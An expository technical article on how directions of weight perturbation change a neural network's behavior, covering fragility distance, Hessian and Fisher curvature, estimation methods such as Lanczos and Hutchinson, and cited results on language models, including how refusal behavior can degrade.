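# Which directions in a neural network's weights change its behavior most, and how this is measured

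## Directions, distances and behaviors: what is being measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimizer changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. After training, developers often change the weights again to fine-tune the model on new data, round the weights to save memory, or merge the model with another. Some of these changes leave the model's behavior almost as it was and others ruin it, and the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. A network can keep working after a large random change to all its weights but fail after a far smaller change in a well-chosen direction.

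We can write all the weights of a network, layer after layer, as one long list θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ). This list is a vector, and also a point in weight space, which has one axis per weight. A language model with seven billion weights is therefore a point in a space of seven billion dimensions. A change to the weights, or perturbation, is a second list of n numbers added to the first, and it has a length and a direction. In a network with only two weights, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

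Separating direction from distance makes it possible to compare directions fairly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) perturbed networks partway through training, either with Gaussian noise or along the gradient of a batch of training examples, then continued training. They rescaled both kinds of perturbation to the same length so that length could not explain a difference in the outcome.

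### Fragility along a direction

Let B(θ) be some measured behavior of the model with weights θ, let v be a direction of length 1, and let t be a tolerance. The fragility of B along v is the smallest distance r at which

|B(θ + r v) − B(θ)| ≥ t.

A short distance means that the behavior is fragile in that direction. The closest published method is in Scherlis and Belrose (2025), *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They pick a quantity, such as the loss, and a cutoff, then use binary search to find how far the weights can move along a direction before the quantity reaches the cutoff. Sometimes the distance is infinite, because some pixels were never used in their test images of handwritten digits, and the weights connected to those pixels could take any value without effect.

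A related measure covers only the direction in which the optimizer is about to move. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) defines the critical learning rate as the smallest at which the next training step would raise the loss. Multiplying this rate by the length of the proposed update again gives a distance along a direction.

The fragility distance depends on the tolerance t, so a claim that a model "tolerates" a perturbation means little without a value for t. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B along a random direction and recorded its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The score fell from 0.88 at the start to 0.83 at a distance of about 209, 0.45 at about 418, and zero at about 502. The fragility distance is therefore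 about 209 with a tolerance of 0.05 and about twice that with a tolerance of 0.4.

### Which behavior

The training loss is the obvious thing to track. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss can stay the same even when the model's behavior changes, because a perturbed model may do better on some inputs and worse on others.

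Tracking the output probabilities directly catches this. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the sum over possible outputs of p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability and q the perturbed model's. If the probabilities of two possible answers change from 90/10 to 80/20, the divergence is about 0.037 nats. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use a cutoff of 0.01 nats, averaged over inputs. They prefer KL to the loss because it constrains behavior more tightly, can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and is exactly zero at the starting weights.

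Benchmark scores behave differently because each answer counts as either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that such scores stay nearly flat over a range of perturbations and then collapse, while a score based on likelihoods changes smoothly in the same model. Thresholding explains part of this, since a model that always outputs its most probable token keeps giving the same answer until another token overtakes it. Chen and colleagues argue that there is more to it, because within the flat range the wording of the answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. KL registers those changes in wording, but the benchmark score does not.

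Attack success rate is also a pass/fail score. It is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. On AdvBench, a collection of such requests, Chen and colleagues record the share of safe responses, which is one minus the attack success rate.

Researchers can combine several measures of behavior. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, treat a perturbed model's predictions as preserved only if the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changes by at most 0.02.

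The word "loss" has two senses in this field. Training loss is a number that can be computed for a model at any time, whereas capability loss and safety loss are deteriorations in behavior. Capability loss means that the model gets worse at something it could do before, such as arithmetic or coding, and it is measured by a fall in a benchmark score or in the likelihood of reference answers. Safety loss is mainly a decline in the model's refusal of harmful requests, and its most direct measure is attack success rate.

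*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines safety loss in a way that is easier to treat mathematically, as the drop in the log-probability that a model gives to reference answers for some alignment skill. If the original model matches the reference distribution exactly, this drop equals the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one. This measure can differ from attack success rate, because a model that starts refusing in new words loses log-probability on the reference refusals without becoming less safe.

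Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is performance on inputs from a different source than the training data, such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs. A model can have poor OOD performance even before anyone perturbs its weights. We can therefore ask both whether a perturbation damages OOD performance sooner than performance on familiar data, and whether models in flatter regions of the loss landscape have better OOD performance before any perturbation.

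### The second-order expansion

For a smooth quantity such as the training loss L, calculus gives an approximation to what happens after a short step of length r along v:

L(θ + r v) ≈ L(θ) + r (g · v) + ½ r² (vᵀHv).

The first term is the loss before the step. In the second term, g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, and g · v is the slope of the loss along v. In the third, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and vᵀHv is the curvature along v, which is how fast the slope changes. The full matrix is far too big to store for a modern model, but software can compute the product Hv for one direction at a time.

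The gradient term drops out in every direction only where the surface is level, and a minimum must be level. If g were not zero, a small enough step against it would lower the loss, and the starting point would not have been a minimum after all. (Saddle points are level too, but there the loss curves downward in some directions.) At a minimum with positive curvature κ along v, the fragility distance for a loss rise of t follows at once:

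r = √(2t/κ).

A hundredfold increase in curvature shortens the distance tenfold.

Real models are not exactly at a minimum. Chen and colleagues point out that training usually ends where the gradient is small but not zero, and that some directions of negative curvature remain. Springer and colleagues remove the gradient term by assuming that the original model is already optimal for every alignment skill, an assumption they call idealized. Measuring KL divergence from the original model avoids the problem, because KL divergence is never negative and a model's divergence from itself is zero. The starting weights are therefore an exact minimum whether or not training has finished, and Ji and colleagues choose KL for this reason.

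*Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) shows that the expansion can fail when the step is too long, even where the loss looks smooth. The function log(1 + eˣ), which appears in the loss of any two-way classifier, has a Taylor series around zero that diverges once |x| exceeds π. For networks, the resulting limit on step length depends on the direction. Sao estimates the limit along a direction v as π/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the rates of the fastest- and slowest-rising output scores along v. Six small trained networks all kept their accuracy at steps shorter than this. Accuracy collapsed at some longer steps but not at others, so a step beyond the limit loses the approximation's guarantee without necessarily breaking the model. Even within the limit, the first three terms may not be enough, because a convergent series can need many terms.

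Ji and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation directly by perturbing Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, one component at a time on a bracket-matching task. They averaged over random directions, where v and −v are equally likely, so the cubic terms cancel and the first correction to the parabola grows as r⁴. With noise at 2.5% of the weights' typical size, the quadratic term matched the measured average to within 0.04% in the median case. With noise at 20%, the model's predictions stayed the same across all 256 random draws in only 52% of cases.

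### A model with a million weights

Suppose a model with 1,000,000 weights sits at a minimum of its loss. The curvature of the loss is 1,000 along 10 perpendicular directions and 0.001 along the other 999,990. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures are its eigenvalues. The curvature along any other unit vector v is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of v along its eigenvector.

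For a random v of length 1, the million squared components add up to 1 and none is favored, so each averages one millionth. The average curvature is then

(10 × 1,000 + 999,990 × 0.001) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.011,

and a unit step raises the loss by half of that. This is a case of a general formula that Springer and colleagues prove: a random step of length η costs on average η²/(2n) times the trace of the curvature matrix, the trace being the sum of its eigenvalues.

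| Direction of the step | Curvature | Loss rise after a unit step | Distance for a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1,000 | 500 | 0.03 |
| Random, on average | 0.011 | 0.0055 | 9.5 |
| One of the flat directions | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 32 |

The weights can move about 300 times farther in a random direction than in the worst one before the loss rises by 0.5. The rise of 500 for a full unit step is unrealistic, because a language model that guessed uniformly at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 11.5 nats. The parabola would become inaccurate long before a step that large. The distances in the last column are more reliable, though they depend on the units used for the weights.

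Curvature also varies somewhat between random directions. A variance formula in Scherlis and Belrose gives a standard deviation of about 0.0045 around the average of 0.011, which puts typical distances between roughly 8 and 12. The ten sharp directions account for only a hundred-thousandth of a random step's squared length, but they contribute 0.010 of the 0.011 average curvature, and so about 90% of the damage.

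### Why random directions behave so alike

Experimenters usually get a random direction by adding to each weight an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. The square of each number averages s², so with n weights the squared length of the direction averages ns² and the length is close to s√n. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) derives this for s = 1 and adds that the spread of the lengths does not grow with the number of dimensions, so it shrinks relative to the length. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) bounds the probability that the squared length differs from its average by at least a fraction a, for a below 1, at 2e^(−na²/8). With a million weights, the probability of a difference of at least 1% is below one in 100,000.

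The standard deviation of the noise and the number of weights therefore determine roughly how far the noise moves the model. In the million-weight model, the random distance of 9.5 corresponds to noise of 0.0095 per weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has far more weights, noise of 0.003 per weight has a length of about 251. Chen and colleagues compare this with the distance that fine-tuning covers. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, moved it by 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates, and an officially fine-tuned version of the model lies 152 away.

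Dividing Gaussian noise by its length gives a random direction, with every direction equally likely. This direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/n, where n is the number of weights. For a million weights, the typical cosine is about 0.001, an angle of 89.94 degrees. By another bound in *Mathematics of Data Science*, the probability that this cosine exceeds 0.0055 in absolute value is below one in 20,000. A set of k perpendicular directions fixed in advance captures about k/n of the random direction's squared length, which is negligible when k is much smaller than n.

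This also explains why a leftover gradient hardly shows up in random tests. If the million-weight model has a gradient of length 0.1, the slope along a typical random direction is about 0.0001. Over a distance of 9.5, that slope changes the loss by about 0.001, while curvature contributes 0.5. Over the same distance straight up the gradient, the slope alone would add 0.95. Chen and colleagues give the same reason for why their random perturbations do not reveal the directions in which the model could still improve.

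The argument assumes that directions are chosen without regard to which ones are sensitive. A fine-tuning step instead follows a gradient computed from data, and Springer and colleagues use the random step only as a null model to compare with real fine-tuning. Random noise may not be uniform across directions either. Kwok and colleagues scaled their noise to each layer's weights at initialization to avoid disturbing some layers more than others, and they acknowledge that this favors some directions. The plain trace formula no longer gives the average effect of such noise, because curvature counts more in the layers that receive more noise.

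## The Hessian: curvature of the loss

The entry of the Hessian H in row i and column j is

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For a smooth loss the order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector u satisfies Hu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the curvature along u.

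Suppose a model with two weights has a Hessian whose diagonal entries are both 5.05 and whose off-diagonal entries are both 4.95. The curvature is 5.05 along each weight, so testing the weights one at a time would not show that some combinations of them affect the loss much more than others. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. At a minimum of the loss, slightly raising both weights by the same amount therefore increases the loss about a hundred times as much as raising one and lowering the other by that amount.

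### Getting at the curvature without the matrix

For a model with seven billion weights, H has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the standard methods use only the Hessian-vector product Hv, which is the change in the gradient per unit of movement along v. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute it from two gradients taken on either side of the model:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

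The finite-difference product takes two gradient evaluations over the chosen data. Automatic differentiation gives an exact product with a similar amount of computation, but it is awkward to use when a model's weights are spread across many processors. The finite-difference method needs a well-chosen step size ε, because a large step brings in higher derivatives and a small one amplifies rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev saw a clear group of large eigenvalues for Pythia-160M, a small language model, when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but not at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻².

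They also used these products to test the common shortcut of treating each layer's curvature separately. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, they compared each layer's part of Hv with the result of moving that layer alone. The error averaged 94% of the size of the correct answer, so most of the change in a layer's gradient came from movement in other layers.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H and rescaling it to length 1. In the two-weight model, (1, 0) becomes (5.05, 4.95), which rescales to about (0.714, 0.700), and the curvature along that direction is already 9.999. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value eventually dominates. The method can therefore return a large negative eigenvalue instead of the top one, and it converges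 slowly when the two largest absolute values are close together.

Power iteration discards every vector but the latest. The Lanczos algorithm uses them all:

1. Start from a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the current vector by H, subtract the components along the earlier vectors, and rescale what is left to get the next one.
3. After m steps, put the coefficients from these subtractions and rescalings into a small m × m matrix T and compute its eigenvalues.

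The eigenvalues of T approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H first. T also gives a rough histogram of the whole spectrum. For each eigenvector of T, the squared first entry estimates the share of q₁ that lies along eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues near the corresponding eigenvalue of T. Because q₁ is random, this share is close to the fraction of H's eigenvalues near that value.

In exact arithmetic, step 2 needs only the two most recent vectors. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and "ghost" copies of eigenvalues appear. Re-orthogonalization removes these copies by keeping all m vectors and subtracting their components again from each new vector. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, skipped this step and accepted the ghosts, which let him work on a single GPU. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of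 the Quadratic Model*, used re-orthogonalization, and their 1,200 vectors for one language model with 150 million non-embedding weights took up about 750 gigabytes.

The number of steps needed depends on how small the eigenvalues of interest are. By a rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) recovered nine outlier eigenvalues of an image classifier's Hessian in 10 steps, because the largest was about 62,000 times the typical small eigenvalue. The directions of the outliers were less certain than their number. The nine-dimensional space computed from 128 images differed by 24 degrees on average from the one computed from 512.

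Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of H, which determines how much a random step raises the loss on average. The method draws a vector z with random entries of +1 or −1 and computes zᵀHz. The contributions from the off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries. This sum is the trace, which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In the two-weight model, z = (1, 1) gives 20 and z = (1, −1) gives 0.2. Their average is 10.1, the exact trace.

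| Method | Result | Hessian-vector products | Model-sized vectors to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Eigenvalue of largest absolute size, with its direction | One per step | About 2 |
| Lanczos without re-orthogonalization | Extreme eigenvalues and a rough histogram, with possible ghosts | m | 3 |
| Lanczos with re-orthogonalization | The same without ghosts | m, plus vector arithmetic that grows as m² | m |
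| Hutchinson | Trace | One per random vector | About 2 |

### The bulk and the outliers

Early studies of networks with a few thousand weights found that most Hessian eigenvalues form a continuous bulk near zero, while a few outliers are much larger. Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard datasets. There were about as many outliers as classes. A great many eigenvalues were zero, which Papyan attributes to the network having far more weights than the 50,000 training images could constrain. Some eigenvalues were still negative even after hundreds of passes through the data.

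Estimation noise can also make near-zero eigenvalues appear negative. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore excludes eigenvalues within a band around zero, scaled to the top eigenvalue, when counting negative curvature.

The chain rule helps to explain the pattern. A classifier turns its weights into scores z, one per class, and the loss ℓ turns the scores into a number. Differentiating twice gives H = G + E, where

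G = average over examples of Jᵀ (∂²ℓ/∂z²) J,

E = average over examples of Σ꜀ (∂ℓ/∂z꜀) (∂²z꜀/∂θ²),

and J holds the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. G is the Gauss-Newton part, the curvature that would remain if the scores were straight-line functions of the weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss it is never negative, and it equals the Fisher information matrix. The remainder E comes from the bending of the scores themselves, weighted by the model's errors: ∂ℓ/∂z꜀ is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the right answer. Any negative curvature must come from E.

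A model with two weights a and b, output ab and loss ½(ab − y)² illustrates both parts. At a = b = 1 the output is 1. If the target y is also 1, the error is zero, so E is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. If the target is 0.5, E changes the eigenvalues to 2.5 and −0.5. The loss curves downward along (1, −1)/√2 because raising a and lowering b by the same amount shrinks their product toward the target.

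### Papyan's knock-out experiments

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) removed G and E, one at a time, from the Hessian of VGG11 trained on images of handwritten digits, and plotted what was left. Removing G eliminated the outliers, while removing E left them in place but greatly shrank the bulk. The outliers therefore come from G and most of the bulk from E, although the test is visual and the split is imperfect. On test images, for example, the upper end of the bulk came from G. The 2018 experiments had also found that E is never negligible compared with G, contrary to an earlier suggestion that a trained network's Hessian is approximately G alone.

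Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explains why there is about one outlier per class. G is an average of products δδᵀ, one for each pairing of a training image with a candidate class. Each vector δ measures how the candidate's score, relative to the other scores, depends on the weights. In trained networks, the vectors for images of the same true class pointed in similar directions, so their average was large compared with the scatter around it. Each product δδᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, as does the same product formed from a class average, so ten large class averages produce ten outliers. In a ResNet50 classifier, the vectors grouped by candidate class early in training and by true class only from about the 18th pass through the data.

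All of these results are for image classifiers, mostly with ten classes. Meterez and colleagues studied a language model, which chose among 8,192 tokens. In runs with batches of 1 and 64 text sequences, there were about as many large eigenvalues as tokens, and their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which produces the token scores. With batches of 1,024, the split between the large eigenvalues and the rest disappeared.

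Below the top group, the eigenvalues declined gradually. In the Gauss-Newton part, they fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank over much of the range that the method could resolve. At that rate, the eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to a million add about as much to the trace as those ranked from a million to ten million. In the earlier million-weight example, by contrast, ten directions accounted for about 90% of the damage from a random step, and all the others were equally flat.

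### The spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter model

Granziol and Juarev also produced what they believe is the first spectral estimate for a language model of about 100 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and Wikipedia articles from wikitext-2, cut into 64-token sequences. They ran 10 Lanczos steps without re-orthogonalization, because storing all the vectors would have taken too much memory.

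The plot shows very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorized this text, since "there are directions of steep descent available", and suggest a possible link to hallucination. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

If the estimate is right, the model is not at a minimum of its loss on these short passages. This is a modest conclusion, because OpenAI did not train the model to minimize this particular loss. The inference about memorization is weak, because Papyan found negative eigenvalues in classifiers even on images they had trained on for hundreds of passes. Negative curvature also doesn't show that the loss falls steeply, since steepness depends on the gradient.

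The size of the negative eigenvalues is uncertain too. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, point out that a small sample of data biases the lowest eigenvalue downward. Suppose one batch has curvatures of 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1 along the same two. The lowest eigenvalue is −1 in each batch, but the average of the two Hessians is zero. Granziol and Juarev could not vary the amount of data for the large model, but for Pythia-160M, using 30 times as much data made little difference to the spectrum.

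Rounding may also matter. If v has length 1, as the formula assumes, Granziol and Juarev's ε of 10⁻⁴ moves each of the 120 billion weights by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size would usually stay the same. They report no obvious signs of low-precision error in the plot.

The estimate contains little information about the bulk. By the 1/m² rule, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/100 of the largest. Meterez and colleagues add that a spectrum with large eigenvalues of both signs roughly halves the effective number of steps, which raises the smallest resolvable eigenvalue to about 1/25 of the largest.

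### How curvature changes during pretraining

Training limits how large the top eigenvalue can stay. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the weights. On a parabola with curvature λ, this multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.01, that threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, and the weights converge to the bottom. At 210 it is −1.1, so they overshoot the bottom by more with each step.

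In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that in small networks the top eigenvalue tends to rise to this threshold and then stay near it, a regime they named the edge of stability. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* describes an initial fall in the eigenvalue before the rise, and notes that most such studies used networks of around 10 million weights.

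In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the top eigenvalues of the Hessian in language models with 93 million to 530 million weights. The largest eigenvalue was very low at initialization, jumped after the first update, and then fell sharply. They argue that this is why training needs a warm-up period with small learning rates. Late in training, smaller batches led to wider basins in the loss, and larger batches led to deeper ones.

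By contrast, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that sharpness rose during pretraining in five language models with public checkpoints, and attributes the rise to learning rate decay.

The two results cover different periods and use different measures. Zhou and colleagues computed top eigenvalues early in training, while the overtraining study measured how much predictions changed under random noise, which depends on many directions at once. The threshold may also help reconcile them. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the threshold at which it will stabilize and the learning rate is low enough for it to grow. A model that starts above that threshold should become flatter, and lowering the learning rate later raises the threshold.

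Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. They measured curvature after rescaling each weight as the optimizer does. At many checkpoints, the learning rate was close to the highest at which training would be stable under a local quadratic model of the loss, but not after large cuts in the learning rate or with small batches.

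Negative curvature persisted throughout, usually at less than a tenth the size of the top eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues, who also rescaled the weights, found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and larger with batches of 1,024. They suspect the cause is nearly inactive neurons, whose tiny gradients make the optimizer's rescaling extreme. So the size of negative curvature relative to positive curvature in language models is unsettled.

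### Steps of finite length

The Hessian gives the curvature at a single point, and the curvature may change a short distance away. In the two-weight model with output ab and target 0.5, the loss at distance r along (1, −1)/√2 is exactly

0.125 − 0.25r² + 0.125r⁴.

The Hessian gives only the r² term. With that term alone, the predicted loss would keep falling as r grows and become negative beyond r = 0.71, while the true loss reaches zero at r = 1 and then rises.

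Cai and colleagues saw the same failure in language models. When they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and continued training, the weights diverged along directions of negative curvature, which would have happened at any learning rate. Training on the actual loss stayed stable.

Small ripples in the loss can make the Hessian overstate fragility. For example, adding the ripple 0.001(1 − cos 100x) to the loss ½x² changes the loss by at most 0.002 but raises the curvature at x = 0 from 1 to 11. The quadratic approximation based on the Hessian then rises by 0.5 at a distance of 0.30, while the actual loss rises that much at a distance of about 1. The Hessian can also understate fragility. The loss ½x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0 but still rises by 0.5 at x = 1.

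In practice, the approximation works better late in training than early on. Meterez and colleagues trained on a quadratic model of the loss built from G alone, which removes negative curvature, and compared the result with ordinary training. When they started 10% or 20% of the way through training, the quadratic model predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the token budget. When they started at 90%, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest stretch they tried.

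Some of the early failure came from the loss function. Keeping the exact cross-entropy and replacing only the network with a linear approximation usually worked for longer. In the run with a batch size of 1, starting at 70%, this approximation worked for 4.5% of the budget instead of 1%.

### Behaviors other than the measured loss

A Hessian depends on both the loss and the dataset. Papyan found that Hessians computed on the training and test images of the same classification task clearly differed in size. For a language model, the Hessians for ordinary text and for a particular behavior could differ much more. Suppose 1% of the examples are harmful requests with refusals, and the curvature along some direction is 1,000 on those examples and zero on the rest. The Hessian of the average loss then has a curvature of only 10 along that direction. By the formula r = √(2t/κ), the weights can move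 only a tenth as far as the average curvature would imply before the loss on the refusals rises by a given amount. If the dataset contains no such requests, the measured curvature along that direction is zero.

A direction in which the training loss is flat can also have a steep slope in another loss, because a minimum of the training loss is generally not a minimum of other losses. For example, if the loss on refusals has a slope of 0.2 along such a direction, a step of 2.5 raises the refusal loss by 0.5 even if its curvature is zero.

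The Hessian of a pass/fail score does not show which weight directions change the score most, even when it is computed on the right dataset. If a model always outputs its most probable token, its attack success rate on a fixed set of requests is a piecewise constant function of the weights. The second derivative of this rate is therefore zero wherever it exists, even right next to a jump.

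## The Fisher information matrix: curvature of the model's outputs

The Hessian depends on which answers count as correct. This is awkward for harmful requests, because a model can decline them in many equally correct ways. The Fisher information matrix avoids this problem by comparing the perturbed model with the original model instead of with correct answers. It is the curvature of the KL divergence between the two models' outputs.

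### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Let p(y | x, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to input x, and let δ be a small change to the weights. For one input, the KL divergence is the average of

log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + δ)

over answers y drawn from the original model. Expanding the second logarithm in powers of δ, as in *A Unified Perspective on Natural Gradient Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022), gives three terms:

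1. The term without δ is zero, because the two logarithms cancel.
2. The linear term is −δ times the average gradient of log p. That gradient is ∇p/p, so averaging it with weights p gives the sum of ∇p over all answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero.
3. The quadratic term is ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the average of −∇² log p.

F, averaged over the chosen inputs, is the Fisher information matrix. It also has a form that needs only first derivatives. If s stands for the gradient of log p, then ∇² log p equals ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason as in step 2, which leaves

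F = average of ssᵀ, over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model.

The curvature vᵀFv along a unit direction v is therefore the average of (s · v)², the squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the model's own answers change along v. It is never negative, and it is zero only if a step along v leaves every answer's probability unchanged to first order on every chosen input.

### Choosing the inputs

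The formula uses answers drawn from the model instead of the correct answers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that they can therefore compute it without labeled data.

The Fisher matrix depends on the inputs it is averaged over, so it can be computed for a single behavior. Springer and colleagues define a separate matrix for each alignment skill by averaging over prompts that require that skill. The leading eigenvectors of each matrix are the weight directions that most change the model's responses to those prompts. If the matrices for harmful requests and exam questions have the same leading eigenvectors, the same small weight changes disturb the model's responses to both.

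A Fisher matrix computed on harmful requests measures every change in the model's responses, including a change from one polite refusal to another. If the responses were first sorted into refusals and non-refusals, the matrix would measure only changes in the refusal rate, and its curvature would be no higher in any direction. A small step can therefore change the refusal rate a lot only in a direction where the full matrix has high curvature, but high curvature doesn't guarantee that it will.

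### How it relates to the Hessian

F equals the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian under cross-entropy loss because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's scores does not depend on the correct answer. This derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of output probabilities, so it is the same whether one uses the correct answer or averages over answers drawn from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the general condition for this equality, which is that the output distribution belongs to an exponential family with the network's outputs as its natural parameters. Squared error also meets this condition if one interprets it as assuming Gaussian noise of fixed size around the prediction.

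In the earlier model with two weights and output ab, changing the target from 1 to 0.5 gave the Hessian a negative eigenvalue. The Fisher eigenvalues are 2 and 0 for both targets, because changing the target does not change the model's output.

Kunstner and colleagues also show that the size of the model's errors limits how much the Hessian can differ from F. A language model's errors never reach zero on ordinary text, because the same words can continue in several ways.

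### True and empirical Fisher

Researchers often replace the sampled answers with fixed ones, such as dataset labels or reference refusals. The average of ssᵀ over these fixed pairs of inputs and answers is the empirical Fisher. The name suggests an estimate of F from data, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that it is not one, because the answers do not come from the model. (Statisticians sometimes use the same name for F itself when the inputs come from a dataset.)

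The empirical Fisher along a direction v is the average squared slope of the fixed answers' log-probabilities, not a curvature. When a model fits every fixed answer perfectly, these slopes are all zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero too, but the Hessian generally is not.

The empirical Fisher fits the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if we treat the probability b of the correct answer as the network's output and −log b as the loss. Kunstner and colleagues agree, but argue that this doesn't justify using the empirical Fisher. A Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the Hessian well when the slope of the loss with respect to the output can shrink to zero, but the slope of −log b is −1/b, which cannot.

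Another defense is that the two Fisher matrices converge when the model fits the data well. But they converge only if the model reproduces the true distribution of answers and there is enough data relative to the model's size. High accuracy does not guarantee a close match. In simple classification problems, Kunstner and colleagues found a good match for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and poor matches for misspecified models with at least 85%.

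Methods that use the empirical Fisher, or something close to it, still work well in practice. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each weight's update with a running average of squared gradients, which resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that such methods work because they dampen noise in the gradients. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, regard the question as partly open. For measuring curvature, one sampled answer per input gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation, so the empirical version has no computational advantage.

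Springer and colleagues derive their theory for the true Fisher, but in their experiments they compute gradients on 100 fixed safe completions from the BeaverTails dataset. Their theory assumes that the original model matches the distribution of reference answers exactly, in which case these completions would be as good as samples from the model. To the extent that it doesn't match, they measured a different matrix from the one in their theorems.

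### A model with one score

Suppose a model has a single score z, refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and complies otherwise. As z rises, the log-probability of refusing changes at the rate 1 − p and that of complying at the rate −p. The true Fisher averages the squares of these rates:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The empirical Fisher uses only the square that belongs to the fixed answer.

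| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, answer fixed as a refusal | Empirical Fisher, answer fixed as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The Fisher information is small when the model is confident in a behavior. As the probability of refusing rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the true Fisher falls about 25-fold. The empirical Fisher computed from refusals falls 2,500-fold, so at 0.99 it understates the curvature about a hundredfold.

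Even the true Fisher is accurate only for small steps. If the probability starts at 0.99, z must fall by about 4.6 before the model is equally likely to refuse or comply. The quadratic term gives a KL divergence of 0.10 nats for that change, but the exact value is 0.64.

In a real network, z depends on the weights, and the Fisher matrix for one input becomes p(1 − p)(∇z)(∇z)ᵀ. Its nonzero eigenvalue can fall because the model has become more confident or because its score has become less sensitive to the weights, and we can't tell which from the eigenvalue alone.

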